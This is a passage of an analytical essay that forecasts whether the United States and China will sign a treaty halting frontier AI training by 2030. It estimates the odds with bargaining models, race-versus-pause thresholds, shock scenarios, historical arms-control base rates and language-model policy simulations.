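Four years is a reasonable period for such talks. The first American–Soviet talks on strategic weapons took two and a half years to produce a treaty, and the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took six, including a long break. The question covers signing rather than ratification because ratification could easily take until after 2030.

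### What would the bargaining produce?

The next step is to estimate what text the governments would agree on. On a scale from 0 to 100, 0 means no commitment, 20 means exchanging test methods and reporting incidents, 40 means registering large training runs, 60 means a cap above the current frontier, verified by inspections, and 100 means the full halt. The inputs are guesses, and the positions are given as ranges.

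| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0–10 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| China | 20–40 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Chip-producing states | 20–40 | 40 | 60 | 24 |
| Other middle powers | 30–70 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

If every position is at the middle of its range, the weighted mean is 21 and the weighted median is 30. The mean falls to 12 if every position is at the bottom of its range and rises to 30 if every position is at the top. The median runs from 20 to 40.

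The median is also sensitive to the salience estimates. If the United States gave the issue a salience of 100 instead of 80, it would hold just over half of the total weight, and the median would drop from 30 to 5. The mean would fall only from 21 to 19. The mean also did better in the tests on European Union decisions, so it is the safer of the two here.

An outcome near 20 is roughly what the US–China dialogue is already meant to produce, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The match doesn't validate the calculation, because anyone choosing the inputs today knows about the dialogue. An outcome of 60 would be 39 points above the forecast, about twice the models' average error in Paris. But if a disaster moved the United States to 60 and everyone else up by 30 points, the mean would be 62.

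### When would each side accept a pause?

The bargaining step leaves out what each state could get by refusing. Roussel and colleagues offer a way to estimate that. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. If the winner raced, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, for a state to prefer pausing.

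If each state is racing for the whole prize and is fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these thresholds:

| State's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 80% (the leader) | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 20% (the follower) | 3.1 | 14.8 |

The gap between the columns shows how much depends on whether rivals trust each other. Two equal rivals that put the loss from a catastrophe at 5 would pause together, but each would race if it expected the other to race.

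The leader's threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low, since the earlier models suggest that a likely winner is hard to recruit. It is low because a pause in this model slows both states equally, so the leader still has an 80 percent chance of winning afterwards. Under Scher and colleagues' halt, by contrast, nobody would win the prize for decades.

Suppose that such a halt is worth 0.3 of the prize to each state. Racing is worth 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.15 × C = 0.68 − 0.15C to the leader, where C is the cost of catastrophe, so the leader prefers the halt only if C is above about 2.5 times the value of the prize. Racing is worth 0.17 − 0.15C to the follower, so it prefers the halt at any cost of catastrophe, though it may still be tempted to cheat. The United States would therefore be harder to recruit than China for a long halt, but China would be harder to recruit for a short pause that preserved the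 American lead.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, which would bring them closer to these thresholds. But their evidence includes President Biden's order on safety testing, which Trump had revoked before their paper appeared, so governments' perceptions of risk can also fall.

### The United States

An estimate for the United States has to cover two presidents, because Trump's term ends in January 2029. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that he becomes willing to sign before he leaves and, if he doesn't, a 10 percent chance that his successor becomes willing by the end of 2030. The chance that either president becomes willing is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or about 15 percent.

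Trump's statements support a low figure. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he described AI as "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. Someone who believes this probably considers the expected harm from a catastrophe much smaller than the value of winning.

His supporters may be less enthusiastic. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was too slow. A majority in each party chose "too fast", which matters more in selectorate theory than the national total. But the question didn't mention a treaty with China, and voters who dislike data centres may object even more to Chinese inspectors.

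The strongest new evidence comes from the AI companies, because their profits are a large part of what a president would give up by signing. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

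Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and asked for a federal law. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. If companies themselves request restrictions, a president risks less by accepting them. But neither company has asked for an indefinite ban on training anything as large as DeepSeek-R1, which would be much stricter than a six-week delay, and their rivals may resist even the milder rules.

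Washington might also regulate its own companies first. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with domestic limits and extending them abroad later, although their earlier plan put international coordination first. They argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer secrets to steal. If so, the United States would give up less by going first than most people assume. Scher and colleagues' estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months is evidence against this, since China could then continue on its own.

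A federal law capping training, or a leading 2028 presidential candidate campaigning for one, would justify sharply raising the estimate for the United States, but another statement about guardrails would not. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and any mention there of a numerical limit or inspections would be useful evidence.

### China

The estimate for China should be conditional on the United States already being willing, since Beijing is unlikely to accept a cap that doesn't bind American companies. The illustrative figure is 0.5 because the evidence conflicts on what China wants and how well it would do in a race.

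Rediff reports that Xi wants AI kept under human control. His main theme this year, though, has been access to AI. According to the Daily Jagran, in July he called for international cooperation on AI and urged countries to use open-source models, and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A ban on large training runs would soon leave China with little new to share. The ban might still appeal to Xi if it also stopped American companies.

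China's outside option depends on how far behind it is. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China is probably "many years behind" in making chips and that Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy with a licence. He has an obvious interest in saying so. A country six months behind in models but years behind in chips may expect the gap to widen, which makes a halt more attractive. If its chips improve quickly, waiting becomes more attractive.

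The low orders could mean Beijing is confident in its own chips or doesn't want to depend on American ones. Either would reduce the value of an offer to lift export controls. A Chinese proposal for a specific cap, or permission for foreigners to inspect even one data centre, would be better evidence. Outsiders know much less about which of Xi's supporters would lose from a halt, so the forecast range should be wider for China than for the United States.

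China could also buy American crops in exchange for American participation. The consultant George Chen told The Straits Times that a farm deal could help Trump at home after the Republicans' midterm losses. In selectorate terms, the gains to some of his supporters from these purchases could offset what others would lose from a limit on AI.

### The chip-producing states

The two leaders could sign an agreement without Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, but these four matter to whether it would work, because a halt that couldn't track new chips would soon fail. If each of the four had a 90 percent chance of cooperating and decided independently, the chance that all four would cooperate would be 0.9^4, or 66 percent. But they wouldn't decide independently, because all of them depend heavily on American security or technology and would face the same pressure.

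The Netherlands' and Japan's record on export controls is the best available evidence of how they would respond to a limit. In October 2022 the United States barred exports of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their own controls the following year, after American pressure, even though their companies lost sales. This suggests they would accept chip tracking if Washington demanded it. A halt to training larger models could cost them more, because AI companies would probably order fewer chips, although they would still need some to run existing models.

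A forecaster would set the inputs by estimating how much of each country's chip income comes from frontier training and how much of that income the two leaders might replace. South Korea's memory makers, for example, also sell chips for phones and ordinary computers. Taiwan raises a problem that money can't solve, because inspectors would need access to its factories under an agreement with China, which claims the island. Inspectors might avoid the question of recognizing Taiwan by arranging access privately with the factories' owners. If Beijing refused even that, a workable agreement would be much less likely.

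### The middle powers

Most other countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so a halt would do them little direct harm. Once the United States and China had agreed, countries that stayed out would also lose access to chips and perhaps face sanctions. Scher and colleagues are therefore probably right that most would join a halt led by both superpowers.

It is less clear what these countries could do before then. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls some of them technological "swing states" and argues that they can gain influence because AI systems are hard to see into. When nobody can judge a model directly, whoever controls the audits and certificates gains power. A middle power might therefore join early in return for hosting the inspectors. The paper also warns that these countries are finding it harder to avoid taking sides, and a country that has taken a side is less useful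 as a neutral inspector.

More efficient training would change the forecast for this group most. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. More countries could then ignore the agreement, which is another reason the proposal restricts research.

### Would they agree on verification?

Even if both leaders wanted a cap, they could fail to agree on how to check it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests judging each version of an agreement by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. By that test, a weakness of the halt is that it leaves the chips in place for running existing models, so a government that decided to leave could immediately use those chips for training.

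Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain would give the other members perhaps a decade of warning, but it would also end the permitted uses that make the agreement tolerable. They prefer to keep the chips and rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement. A government that doubts the threat would want tougher terms than its rival is likely to accept, so the illustrative chance of agreement is only 0.4 even once both governments are willing.

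### The calculation

A disaster could change all of these estimates at once, so the forecast needs separate scenarios with and without such a shock. A shock here means an event caused by an AI system that kills at least 1,000 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The definition is based on the harm done and not on the political reaction, because the reaction is part of what is being forecast. The incidents of summer 2026 fall far short of these thresholds.

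| | No shock | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| United States is willing | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| China is willing, if the United States is | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| They agree on verification, if both are willing | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both sign | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Chance of the scenario | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Contribution to the forecast | 0.024 | 0.058 |

The total is about 8 percent, and about 70 percent of it comes from the scenario with a shock. All the inputs are illustrative. American willingness after a shock is only 0.6 because a frightened government might try to defend itself by building better AI faster instead of stopping.

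Changing one input at a time shows which inputs matter most. If the chance of a shock were 40 percent instead of 20, the forecast would rise to 13 percent. Hardware that raised the chance of agreeing on verification by 20 percentage points in both scenarios would raise the forecast to 11 percent. If the United States were no more than 30 percent likely to be willing after a shock, the forecast would fall to 5 percent.

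The inputs are so uncertain that the true figure could lie well outside that range. A pessimist could reasonably put the chance of both signing at 0.3 percent without a shock and 10 percent with one, and the chance of a shock at 10 percent, which gives a total of about 1 percent. An optimist could reasonably put the chance of both signing at 10 percent without a shock and 58 percent with one, and the chance of a shock at 40 percent, which gives 29 percent.

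Timing lowers the forecast too. A shock in the autumn of 2030 could hardly produce a treaty by December. If negotiators need two years after a shock, it must happen by the end of 2028. If shocks are equally likely at any time, the chance of one by then is about 11 percent, which brings the total down to 6 percent. Requiring ratification would also lower the forecast. SALT II, an American-Soviet treaty signed in 1979, never received the Senate's consent. If a signed treaty had an even chance of ratification, the 8 percent forecast for signing would become 4 percent for ratifying.

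### How this compares with base rates

Past agreements give a rough check, but the result depends on which ones count as similar. China and the United States have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting their weapons in the 62 years since China's first nuclear test in 1964. A standard way to estimate a chance from a record with no successes is to add one success and one failure, which gives 1 in 64 a year, or about 6 percent over four years.

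The American–Soviet record is much more encouraging. The two countries signed bilateral treaties limiting nuclear weapons or tests in 1972, 1974, 1976, 1979, 1987 and 1991. They therefore signed one in six of the 42 years from 1950 to 1991, a rate that implies a 46 percent chance of at least one in four years. But they signed the first more than 20 years after the Soviet Union tested a bomb, and ten years after both governments saw in the Cuban missile crisis how close they were to war.

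The United States and China have also both accepted a treaty with foreign inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention. They ratified it in 1997, when many other countries were joining and neither expected chemical weapons to decide a future war. Frontier AI is a poor match for that case, so 6 percent seems the better starting point. The calculation gives no strong reason to move far from it unless a shock occurs.

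### What human forecasters expect

No forecasting platform seems to offer a question that closely matches this one. The nearest is Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*. In a July 2026 copy of the page, 86 forecasters gave a 35 percent chance that such an organisation would be established with at least three members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States). The page's listed factors include American opposition, which lowers the chance, and a possible AI disaster, which raises it.

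That doesn't conflict with a forecast of 8 percent. The question would resolve yes even if France, Germany and Italy set up a research body without the United States, China or any limit on training. The estimate also predates the September summit between Trump and Xi, so it can't be used to judge whether their dialogue made a difference. A direct comparison would require a Metaculus question about a cap.

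### What language models can add

Researchers have also begun to simulate governments with language models. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play six parties to the dispute over Greenland, including the United States, Denmark and Russia. They used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to factors such as material gain, reciprocity and respect for norms. Those estimates describe the language models, and nobody knows how closely they match the priorities of the real governments.

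In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) did more to test such simulations against actual events. They collected 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy documents on AI and asked language models to predict which proposals would pass, whom they would affect and whether each party would gain or lose. They scored predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of adopted proposals and the share of failed proposals that a method identifies correctly. Predicting that everything will pass scores 0.5.

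| Information used to predict whether a proposal passes | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The proposal alone | 0.80 |
| Only the jurisdiction it came from | 0.86 |
| The proposal and earlier events | 0.89 |

A language model that read the proposal therefore did worse than a simple rule based on where the proposal came from. The model did slightly better than the rule when it was given information about earlier events. A simulation with separate agents scored 0.96, but Le and colleagues don't rely on that figure because they consider it contaminated. For a cleaner test, they have set aside 68 predictions about pending measures to score after the current Congress ends in January 2027.

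A single model that considered all the parties together predicted who would gain or lose better than separate agents playing the different parties. It scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the agents scored 0.65 working alone and 0.70 after exchanging messages for three rounds. Training a small model on past cases improved its predictions.

The most relevant result for a US–China agreement comes from a simulation in which agents formed 77 coalitions, none with members from both the American and Chinese blocs. When Le and colleagues instructed the agents to reach across the divide, 37 of 72 coalitions included both sides. The same simulation can therefore produce either forecast, depending on the instructions. Le and colleagues conclude that the models start with a strong assumption that the two blocs stay apart. That assumption may be right, but it didn't come from the simulated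 bargaining.
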